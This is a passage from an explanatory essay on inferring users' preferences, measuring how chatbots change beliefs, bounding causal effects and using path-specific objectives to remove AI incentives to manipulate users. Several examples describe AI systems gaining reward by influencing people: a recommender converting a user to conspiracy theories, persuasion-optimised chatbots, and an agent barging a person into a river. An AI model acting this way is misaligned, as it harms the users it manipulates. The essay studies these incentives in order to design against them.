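The long-term recommender scored 35% lower on the sum than the myopic one, which scored 40% lower than the penalised one. The 40% gap is weak evidence that the penalised recommender is better for users, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The 35% gap is more informative, since both recommenders were trained only for engagement. The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, which is more than the paper's word "slight" suggests. The penalised recommender's items also suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones, so it may have partly served their past preferences.

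These figures rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which a real platform would not have. When Carroll and colleagues instead used the learned model for both training and scoring, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. Its estimate of the penalised recommender's sum was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. But its estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36, which made the recommender that designers would most need to catch look much better than it was.

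### What the choice model and past data supply

The method can infer preferences from choices only because the researchers supply the choice model. Suppose a user whose slates contain equal numbers of political and sports posts picks politics 73% of the time, and 88% of the time a month later. Under the rule above, the logarithm of the odds of picking politics equals $\beta$ times how much more the user values political posts than sports posts. This logarithm has risen from 1 to 2, which has two possible explanations that can't be distinguished from the choices alone. If $\beta$ is still 1, the user's preference for politics has doubled. If $\beta$ has risen from 1 to 2, the user likes politics no more than before and only chooses more consistently.

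Carroll and colleagues consider it almost necessary to assume a known choice model for their problem. They add that assuming only this model is an improvement on earlier simulations, including Kasirzadeh and Evans's, which assumed the whole process by which preferences change.

They also tested the method with a wrong choice model, and its estimates stayed close to those of an ideal method given an exact model of the simulated users. However, the wrong model differed from the right one only in its values of $\beta$, and larger errors in $\beta$ gave worse results. Worse choice models also predicted choices less accurately, so a platform could use prediction errors to find a better one. Prediction errors would not help with the political posts, where both explanations predict the same choices. The paper acknowledges that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply identical choices.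 In the simulation, restricting those beliefs to a few smooth peaks was enough to recover good estimates.

Real users may not follow any rule of this form. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to limit how much their preferences change. Under the choice model, an ignored post would count as one the user disliked, even though the user may have avoided it because it was tempting.

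Estimating preference shifts also requires that past recommenders showed people enough variety. Half the simulated training data came from a recommender that chose at random among slates that each favoured one type of content. The other half came from one that showed an even mix 80% of the time. The network was forecasting the effects of the random recommender, which always shows an even mix and so behaves much like the second recommender in the training data.

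If a platform's feeds have never contained more than 20% provocative posts, it has no record of how preferences change at 80%. Suppose preferences moved by 1 point when the share was 10% and by 2 points when it was 20%. At 80%, they might move by 8 points, or the shift might level off at 3, and the forecast would depend on how the network extrapolates.

### Preferences and planning

Even complete data on behaviour could not replace the choice model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person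 wants.

Someone who watches videos until two every morning may love the videos and plan well, or may want to sleep and plan badly. Observing the person in other situations would not show which is true, because the theorem already assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring simple explanations does not reliably rule out far-fetched ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, so every action is perfectly rational. A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone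 will pay for chocolate or for wine. The argument that realistic explanations are longer is informal, and the formal results hold only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

They also show that every explanation has an equally simple opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and plans to get the result they like least. The choice model has the same ambiguity. Because it depends on $\beta\,u\cdot x$, reversing the sign of $\beta$ and of every preference leaves its predictions unchanged. Researchers exclude the reversed version by assuming people tend to choose what they like.

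Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what people want or what counts as rational, and it cannot be learned from observation alone. Allcott and colleagues made such an assumption when they treated the time limits people set in advance as better evidence of their wishes than the time they spent on their phones. That is reasonable, but someone who sets limits out of guilt and would rather scroll could behave the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree.

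### How errors in the human model spread

Even if some assumption is unavoidable, a wrong one can do a lot of harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming people were rational apart from random mistakes harmed the inference far more than their irrationality itself did. For example, one simulated person took a small reward nearby because they were too short-sighted to see a larger one further off. An observer who assumed they could see both would conclude that they valued the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

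Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to very wrong inferences about their preferences. In the worst case, when actions can vary continuously, the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but has preferences very far from the ones it infers. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

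Their second theorem is more encouraging. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true preferences and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le \frac{2}{c}\,\bar D.$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, and $c$ is larger when choices depend more sharply on preferences. If $\bar D$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.5, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of about 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The main condition is that as one preference grows stronger, an action that has become less likely does not become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

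They also tested the idea with ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers used different models of the pilots to infer the landing pad's location from the flights. The closer a model came to the pilots' behaviour, the more accurate the inferred location was.

This is good evidence that better models of people can help. But the researchers already knew the single number they were inferring, and nobody knows the true answer for the users of a feed. They also assume that the right human model would yield a unique answer, so their theorem does not resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

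### An explicit signal as an anchor

Platforms sometimes get more direct evidence of what users want, such as a complaint. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) use such evidence to connect behaviour to a latent state, whether a user values a notification. They studied three days of Twitter notification data from millions of users, and their evidence was the "See less often" button, which few people press. They call the button an anchor and assume that nobody presses it on a notification they value. This assumption lets them tell which of two hidden groups is the satisfied one, which they could not do from clicks alone.

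For their proof to hold, pressing the button must depend on value, whatever else the user did, and must not affect the other behaviours. It must also be equally strong evidence of value whether or not the user opened the notification first.

Even then, the researchers need to know how often people click on notifications they value. To estimate this, Milli and colleagues compare notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones that its algorithm chose, and assume that users value none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users click on 2% of the random notifications and 5% of the chosen ones, this assumption implies that they click on 8% of the notifications they value and 2% of the rest. If users in fact valued 10% of the random ones, the same data would imply rates of 8.75% and 1.25%. The researchers call the approach a heuristic and warn that an algorithm designed to get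 clicks may raise the click rate without adding value.

The results also depend on which arrows the diagram includes. In one version, a click implied only a 32% chance that the user valued the notification, below the 50% assumed at the outset, and most other behaviours also lowered the estimate. People were more likely to press the "See less often" button after clicking on or opening a notification, so clicks counted as a sign of dislike in the model. When the researchers added arrows from clicking and opening to the button, a click implied a 65% chance, following a link 84% and replying 93%.

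That order is plausible, but this is a weak test of the final diagram because Milli and colleagues had revised it after getting implausible results. They propose comparing the estimates with surveys of what users value, but don't report doing so.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platform restrictions and short observation periods limit studies of real users, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. Some researchers now use language models as simulated users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 of them saw only action and horror films, then rated 500 films chosen at random. These simulated users tended to give higher ratings to the genres they had seen, especially after 20 pages of recommendations. People show a similar exposure effect, but a language model may have learned about it from text, and the paper calls for further validation.

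A platform could test a preference forecast by giving a small random group the new recommender, then asking that group and a comparison group what they want to see. Their answers would not depend on the choice model.

### Whose evaluation counts

Even a platform that knew every user's state exactly would have to decide how to judge a change in it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model each person as having a cognitive state, $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. Each state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change the state, so the same person may score the same action differently at different times.

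In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob currently rates exposure at −100, but as a believer he would rate further exposure at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores zero. If the objective scores each action by how Bob rates it at the time, three exposures total +100, so the best policy is to convert him. They argue that recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement implicitly have this objective. The "See less often" button would not remove the incentive to convert Bob, because he would stop pressing it once he believed.

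If the objective instead scores every action by Bob's initial state, three exposures score −300 in total, and the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the system first encounters him, the same objective favours keeping him one. Scoring by his final state favours converting him even if the system can act only once.

Nothing about Bob is hidden in this example, yet the numbers do not determine which score to use. Most people will side with the original Bob because they disapprove of conspiracy theories. But suppose the system could instead encourage him to learn the piano. He hates the idea now but would later be glad he learned. The numbers could be identical, and many people would approve of the influence.

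The 2022 safe-shift method roughly corresponds to scoring actions by the states a person would have passed through without the system. This would protect Bob, but it doesn't aim to help anyone improve on what would have happened anyway. It can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Without the system, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. Scoring actions by that ambition would lead the system to push him into poetry, which he would then rate at −10 at every step.

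Derek's change in preferences does not help the system achieve its objective, so in a causal influence diagram of this objective the change is a side effect, and the system has no instrumental control incentive on his state. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's states develop differently than they would if the system did nothing.

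They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. The strictest allows a policy only if the person, in every state they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction.

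## Bounds on a chatbot's effect on belief

In the example of Bob, Carroll and colleagues could stipulate that conspiracy theories would make him a believer. For a real chatbot, researchers have to estimate such an effect, usually by asking people what they think after a conversation. The answers are proxies for belief, and researchers can use them to confine the effect to a range even if nobody knows exactly how accurate they are.

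### What persuasion experiments measure

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final ratings between people the model tried to persuade and a control group. It was 10.6 points when the researchers instructed the model to provide facts and evidence, and 8.3 when they instructed it only to be as persuasive as possible. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

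In a preprint first released in June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to research the issues in advance. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters moved ratings by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

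In the preprint's last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

An AI may be able to change what people do without changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Across versions of the AI, the effect on support for the petition was only weakly correlated with the effect on signing (0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second). With so few conditions, however, a true correlation of 0.5 would not be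 surprising. Stronger evidence is that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already did.

A diagram needs separate nodes for a survey answer, a donation and a belief. Arrows run from the conversation to all three, and from belief to the answer and the donation. For example, someone might give 50 pence because they now believe the charity saves lives, or because it feels rude to refuse after a friendly chat.

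The direct arrow to the answer includes demand effects, which occur when participants work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson in which telling more than 12,000 people the hypothesis did not alter the results. This is some evidence that guessing a study's purpose doesn't bias participants' answers, but it is weaker evidence about people who have just spent 15 minutes with a partner pressing them to agree.

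In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked participants in the attitude experiments for their opinions, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain by people saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. That is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points reflect real changes of mind, but the other 11 could have been either real changes that faded or polite answers that participants stopped giving. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

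### Reporting every compatible value

The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification for problems like this. Researchers report every value compatible with the data and the assumptions they are prepared to defend, instead of adding assumptions until the data give a single answer. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2020) argues that a range based on justifiable assumptions is better than an exact answer based on dubious ones.

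Missing answers are the simplest case. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or not, then ask whether its medical advice is as reliable as a doctor's. Of those who answer, 24% say yes without the chatbot and 66% say yes with it, a difference of 42 points. But 5% of each group leave before the question. If everyone who left the chatbot group would have said no, and everyone who left the other group would have said yes, the shares saying yes would be 62.7% and 27.8%, a difference of 35 points. If those answers were reversed, the difference would be 45 points. Without any assumption about the people who left, the effect on answers is therefore between 35 and 45 points.

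In the 2026 preprint, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left before giving a final answer, and the dropout rate differed between conditions in two of the four experiments. The researchers checked the AI's advantage over humans with Lee bounds, which discard either the highest or the lowest ratings from the group with the lower dropout rate. The advantage remained positive in both cases.

### From answers to beliefs

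Now suppose that everyone answers, but some people's answers don't match their beliefs. Write $a$ for the share of believers who say yes, $b$ for the share of non-believers who say yes, $y$ for the total share who say yes and $p$ for the share who believe. As in the earlier mood survey, $y=ap+b(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{y-b}{a-b},$$

provided that believers are more likely than non-believers to say yes.

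Suppose earlier studies show that the survey catches 70–100% of believers and clears 80–100% of non-believers, so $a$ is between 0.7 and 1 and $b$ is between 0 and 0.2. If the error rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

$$p_1-p_0=\frac{y_1-y_0}{a-b}=\frac{0.66-0.24}{a-b}=\frac{0.42}{a-b},$$

where the subscript 1 marks the chatbot group. The denominator is at most 1, when nobody misreports, and at least $0.7-0.2=0.5$. The shift in belief is therefore between 42 and 84 points. Errors that are equally common in both groups can only make the difference in answers smaller than the difference in beliefs, so 42 is the minimum.

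The chatbot may change how people answer as well as what they believe. Such demand effects could make the error rates differ between groups, in which case each group needs its own calculation. A given share of yes answers implies fewer believers if either believers or non-believers are more likely to say yes. The implied share of believers is therefore smallest when $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, and largest when $a=0.7$ and $b=0$.

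| | Fewest believers | Most believers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot (24% yes) | 0.04 / 0.8 = 5% | 0.24 / 0.7 = 34.3% |
| With the chatbot (66% yes) | 0.46 / 0.8 = 57.5% | 0.66 / 0.7 = 94.3% |

The smallest possible shift is 57.5 minus 34.3, or about 23 percentage points, and the largest is 94.3 minus 5, or about 89. The smallest shift occurs if 30% of believers don't say yes when they haven't talked to the chatbot, but all believers and a fifth of non-believers say yes after talking to it.

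If less is known about the survey, the range widens. Suppose it correctly identifies 50–100% of believers and 60–100% of non-believers. Each group's yes rate is a weighted average of $a$, the rate among believers, and $b$, the rate among non-believers. The chatbot group's 66% therefore requires $a$ to be at least 0.66, and the other group's 24% requires $b$ to be at most 0.24. If both groups share the same $a$ and $b$, $a-b$ is between 0.42 and 1, and the shift in belief is between 42 and 100 points.

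If the rates at which believers and non-believers say yes may differ between the two groups, as few as $0.26/0.6=43.3\%$ of people could be believers with the chatbot, and as many as $0.24/0.5=48\%$ without it. The chatbot's effect on belief then lies between about −5 and 100 percentage points, so it could be zero. For example, 45% of people in each group might be believers. Without the chatbot, 53% of believers and no non-believers say yes, for a total of 24% of the group. With the chatbot, every believer and 38% of non-believers say yes, for a total of 66%.

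The ranges would be less informative for effects as small as those in the real experiments. Suppose the share of yes answers rose only from 24% to 34%. With the original error rates, the shift in belief would be between 10 and 20 points if those rates were equal across groups, but between −17 and 44 points if they could differ. Whether a conversation changes how honestly people answer can therefore matter more than the survey's overall accuracy.

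Researchers can sometimes bound a treatment's effect without knowing the error rates. Finkelstein and colleagues do this for a made-up randomised trial, assuming that the treatment affects the recorded outcome only through the true one. That assumption alone does not restrict the treatment's average effect. They can establish that the effect is positive if they also assume that the treatment never lowers the true outcome and that a higher true outcome never lowers the recorded one.

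The same reasoning works for the chatbot. If the conversation affects answers only through belief, people change their answers only if their beliefs change, so at least 42% of people must have changed their beliefs. If the chatbot also talks nobody out of the belief, and believing never makes anyone less likely to say yes, the share of people who hold the belief rises by at least 42 points. But the first assumption rules out demand effects, which were the reason for doubting the survey.

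### From belief to reward

The chatbot's incentive to change beliefs depends on how the change affects its reward, so bounding the change alone does not bound the incentive. Suppose the chatbot's reward is the number of people who return the next day, and its optimal policy is to persuade them. The instrumental control incentive on belief then depends on how many of those who return would stay away if they had the same conversation but held the belief they would have had without the conversation.

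If the belief raises every person's chance of returning by between 10 and 30 percentage points, and the chatbot talks nobody out of it, the incentive is between $0.23\times0.10$ and $0.89\times0.30$, or about 2 to 27 extra visits per 100 people. If the belief might have no effect on returning, the lower limit is zero even if the survey is perfect. The chatbot could then convince everyone without gaining any visits, and the change in belief would be a side effect.

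The petition experiments show how weak the link between attitude and reward can be. In the first study, telling the AI to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. Yet signing rose by about the same amount in both cases, 12 points with the information instruction and 13 with the others. If the instructions differed only in how much they changed attitudes, the extra attitude change produced no more signatures, and a system rewarded for signatures would have little incentive to influence attitudes. But the other instructions may have been better at getting signatures directly, which would hide an effect of attitude. As with Models A and B, the total effects don't determine how much of the change in signing came through attitude.

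Designers can also reward persuasion itself. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's opinion. The chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted change. Selecting replies this way raised the persuasive effect of two open-source models by 2.3 points on average. Like a feed rewarded for users' reports of their mood, such a system has an incentive to influence people's ratings as well as the beliefs behind them.

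### Hidden confounding

Comparing how often believers and non-believers return can mislead researchers about the belief's effect, because beliefs aren't assigned at random. For example, people with a chronic illness might both trust the chatbot more and have more questions for it. If the records don't include illness, it is a hidden confounder. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

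One common measure is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. If believers return $R$ times as often as non-believers, then

$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

Suppose 60% of believers return and 30% of non-believers do, so $R$ is 2 and $E$ is about 3.4. Illness could explain the whole difference only if it were at least 3.4 times as common among believers and made people at least 3.4 times as likely to return (one ratio could be smaller if the other were larger). If both ratios were 2, believing would still make people at least 1.5 times as likely to return.

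Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a similar method for linear regression. It measures a confounder's strength by how much variation the confounder explains after accounting for the variables already in the analysis. If half the people in the example are believers, a hidden factor would have to explain about 27% of the remaining variation in both belief and return visits to reduce the estimated effect to zero. Researchers can compare that figure with the share explained by a factor they have measured, such as age. If age explains 3% of each, the hidden factor would have to be about nine times as strong. Neither method can show whether such a factor exists.

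Random assignment makes this analysis unnecessary for the chatbot's effect on answers, donations or visits. It does not help with the effect of belief on visits, because the researchers randomised the conversation, not the belief.

Researchers can ask a similar question about demand effects, which randomisation doesn't prevent either. Suppose believers always say yes, and non-believers never do unless they have talked to the chatbot. If the chatbot had not changed belief at all, 55% of non-believers would then have to say yes after the conversation. Someone who considers that absurd can conclude that the chatbot changed some minds, if believers in the comparison group answer honestly.

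### Calculating bounds automatically

The ranges so far needed only simple algebra because the example has few variables and each takes only two values. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) provides an algorithm for more complicated diagrams and a software package, autobounds. The user supplies a causal graph, the data, the assumptions and the quantity of interest, and the software calculates the range.

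The method works because, when every observed variable has a limited number of values, people can differ in only a limited number of relevant ways, however complicated the hidden causes are. In the chatbot example, there are four belief types: people who would believe either way, people who would never believe, people whom the chatbot persuades, and people whom it talks out of the belief. A person's answer can depend on both belief and conversation, which gives four situations and 16 possible patterns of yes and no. Combining the four belief types with the 16 answer patterns gives 64 types of person. If the conversation affects answers only through belief, there are only four answer patterns and so 16 types of person.

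The unknowns are the shares of people of each type. The data and assumptions become equations and inequalities that these shares must satisfy, and the algorithm finds the smallest and largest effects consistent with them. It divides the possible solutions into regions, calculates limits on the effect in each, and discards regions that cannot contain a more extreme value than those already found. If the user stops it early, the range is still valid but may be wider than necessary, and the software reports how much narrower it could become.

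One of the paper's simulations shows how much a single assumption can narrow the bounds. Researchers encourage a randomly chosen group of people to take a treatment, but not everyone complies. The true average effect is −0.25. With few assumptions, the bounds are −0.63 and 0.37, so the effect could be positive or negative. Assuming that encouragement affects the outcome only through the treatment narrows them to −0.55 and −0.15, so the effect must be negative.

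If we add the false assumption that nobody does the opposite of what they are encouraged to do, no solution fits the data, and the software reports this. A standard method would have given no warning and would have estimated the effect on people who comply at −0.74, about twice its true value of −0.36.

*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) uses the same algorithm to study what happens when assumptions are wrong. The main obstacle is computing time, which can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories, as *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) notes. An analyst would therefore probably have to group a 100-point opinion scale into a few levels. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) shows how to tell from the graph when the calculation reduces to a linear programme,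 which standard software can solve efficiently.

### Ranges too wide to act on

In *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, Maringgele and Etesami (2026) acknowledge the usual complaint about bounds, which is that they are "often too wide to be decision-relevant". With bounds of 23 and 89 points, the shift in belief could be moderate or nearly total. A company could cite the lower figure and its critics the higher one, and both figures would be consistent with the data.

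Assuming equal error rates would narrow the range to between 42 and 84, but the extra precision is of little use if nobody has checked that assumption. The wider range still rules out the claim that the chatbot changed no minds, as long as the limits on the error rates are right. It also shows which measurement would help most.

Maringgele and Etesami propose choosing experiments by how much they are guaranteed to narrow the range, whatever the result. Their criterion clearly ranks the experiments in the chatbot example where error rates may differ between groups. The range starts 66 points wide. The table shows the widest it could still be after researchers learned one of the four error rates exactly.

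| What researchers learn | Greatest remaining width |
|---|---|
| How often believers say yes after talking to the chatbot | 38 points |
| How often non-believers say yes without the chatbot | 47 points |
| How often believers say yes without the chatbot | 63 points |
| How often non-believers say yes after talking to the chatbot | 64 points |

The first two matter most because they concern the larger part of each group, believers in the chatbot group and non-believers in the other. Learning both would leave a range at most 19 points wide. Studying only the non-believers who say yes to please the chatbot would narrow the range least, though researchers concerned about demand effects might choose to study them.

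The number of possible experiments grows quickly with the number of variables, and Maringgele and Etesami prove that finding the best combination within a budget is computationally hard in general. They also show how to use the graph to exclude experiments that cannot guarantee any improvement. In their tests, this removed between 50% and 88% of the candidate experiments on average.

To measure the first error rate, researchers need evidence of belief other than the survey answer. They could let participants choose whether the chatbot or a doctor replies to a real medical question for free, then compare those choices with the survey answers. This evidence also has a construct validity problem, since people might choose the chatbot because it replies faster.

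An analyst interested in the incentive might do better to study how the belief affects return visits instead. Suppose the belief raises the chance of returning by between zero and 30 percentage points. Even if researchers established that belief had shifted by exactly 60 points, the incentive could still be anywhere from zero to 18 extra visits per 100 people. Only evidence about the belief's effect on returning could raise the lower limit above zero.

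## Removing an incentive over a state that cannot be measured

Designers could try to train a chatbot so that it gains nothing by changing users' beliefs, even if nobody can tell how much it would otherwise gain. Farquhar and colleagues propose a general method in which designers include the hidden state in the causal influence diagram, then train the system only on effects of its actions that do not pass through that state. This method doesn't require designers to decide which beliefs are good for users to hold, whereas rewarding the system for what users believe would.

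### Delicate and stable states

A delicate state, such as a user's mood, is both manipulable (easy to harm by deliberate influence) and subtle (hard to specify a reward for). There may be no acceptable ranking of political beliefs, for example, or designers may have a ranking in mind but be unable to write it down. The obstacle can also be technical, as when the state is the mechanism that computes the reward, and a system that alters it may also remove the penalty for altering it.

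Removing an incentive addresses only deliberate influence, so the method also requires the state to be stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut even if you use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions.

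Habit is probably less stable. In the bonus experiment, phone use raised later use, so a popular feed could form habits even if it gained nothing from them. The persuasion experiments don't settle whether beliefs are stable, because most of them tested systems that researchers had instructed to persuade. One example of harm shows that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

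### The path-specific objective

A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted causal paths. To compute it, designers choose a default action, $\bar a$, and work out the value the delicate state $Z$ would have had after it. They then score each possible action $a$ by the utility it would produce if $Z$ took that value and everything else responded to $a$ as usual:

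$$\text{score}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right].$$

When the system acts repeatedly, designers also have to assume a policy for its later actions.

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a simple example. A system chooses five posts in advance and offers them one at a time until the user leaves. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click on all the others. Five cat posts average 0.97 clicks and five panda posts average 2, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas.

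Now suppose the delicate state is the user's opinion of pandas and the objective holds it at its original value. Each panda post then has a 0.4 chance of a click, and the five together score 0.66, so the system shows cats and gets about half the clicks it otherwise would. The designers did not need to decide whether becoming fond of pandas is bad.

They did need a value for the state after the default action. There are three ways to impute one.

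| Method | Imputed state | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would have followed under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | What a rule predicts from the previous state | Knowledge of how the state usually changes |
| Fixed state | The state at a chosen starting point | A record of that state, and little natural change |

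Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three methods and regard the other two as heuristics. The predicted-clicks redesign is a fixed-state method because it relies on the user's original opinions.

### The barging example

In another example, a system has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow, and a person standing beside a river blocks the short one.

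| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A system that maximises reward barges the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. Under a path-specific objective with the person's position fixed at "on the path", the short path is worth nothing even after barging, so the system takes the long path and earns 1. If barging carried a penalty of 11 that the designers had left out of the reward, the reward maximiser's true score would be −1 and the second system's would still be 1.

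Farquhar and colleagues also tested a system that took a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident. When it did, the objective used the person's new position, and the system took the short path. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. They consider this flexibility desirable because the system responds to where the person is without moving the person for its own benefit. But the objective gives it no reason to help someone out of the river.

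The researchers admit that designers could simply have penalised barging in this case. A penalty is much harder to write when the delicate state is a belief.

### Why experiments cannot determine the score

The score combines an action's real effects with a state that would have followed a different action. When the system acts only once, experiments can sometimes identify this combination, if researchers can measure the state and no hidden factor affects both the state and the outcome. When it acts over several steps, experiments usually can't identify the combination, because of a theorem in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005).

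Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that in their model can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The direct effect depends on whether each patient would have pneumonia on AZT, but the effect through antibiotics must be based on whether the same patient would have it without AZT. No experiment shows both for the same patient. Researchers can answer the equivalent question about painkillers because in the model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

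In general, experiments cannot identify the effect if the action affects some variable by a permitted path, and that variable affects the outcome by both a permitted path and an excluded one. If there is no such variable and there are no hidden common causes, experiments can identify the effect. Farquhar and colleagues' sentence about this theorem has a stray negation that reverses its meaning. Avin and colleagues call the variable a recanting witness, because it would have to take one value on one path and another value on the other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the requirement as edge consistency, meaning that each arrow leaving the treatment must carry a single treatment value.

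A recommender that acts over several days easily produces this pattern. Its posts may lead a user to subscribe to a political channel, and subscribing affects later clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinion. In an example adapted from the theorem's proof, subscribers come to hold opinion 1 and other users don't, and a user clicks tomorrow only if they subscribe and hold opinion 1. Opinion is the delicate state, and neutral posts are the default.

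| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribe after either kind of post | 0 | 1/3 |
| Subscribe only after provocative posts | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Subscribe only after neutral posts | 1/3 | 0 |
| Never subscribe | 0 | 1/3 |
| Click rate after provocative posts | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Click rate after neutral posts | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Path-specific score of provocative posts | 0 | 1/3 |
| Path-specific score of neutral posts | 1/3 | 1/3 |

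To score provocative posts, we give users the subscriptions they would have after provocative posts and the opinions they would have after neutral ones. The only users who then click are those who would subscribe after either kind of post. Population 1 has no such users, so the objective favours neutral posts. In Population 2 both kinds of post score equally, so any small extra advantage for provocative posts would lead the system to show them. No experiment can distinguish the two populations, even if researchers could set subscriptions and opinions directly.

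Stronger assumptions can solve the problem. Avin and colleagues note that these effects can be identified in linear models despite the recanting witness. In a simulator, programmers can run the same simulated user twice. Carey points to the assumptions that Carroll and colleagues used to infer preferences from long sequences of choices.

According to *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026), effects of this kind still generally cannot be identified without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) and *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) study a related effect that can be identified even when a recanting witness is present. The first of these two also uses proxies to allow for unmeasured confounding.

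That effect would not be a safe substitute, because it gives the witness the same value on every path. In the example, users would have the subscriptions that provocative posts lead to and the opinions that those subscriptions lead to. Provocative posts would score 2/3, their full click rate, and the system could still gain by changing opinions through subscriptions.

### Rough imputation

Farquhar and colleagues argue that designers can remove the incentive without knowing the exact score. Designers must impute a state that doesn't depend on the action being scored or on anything that action affects. Then no path runs from the action through the delicate state to the score, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on that state, however inaccurate the imputed value is.

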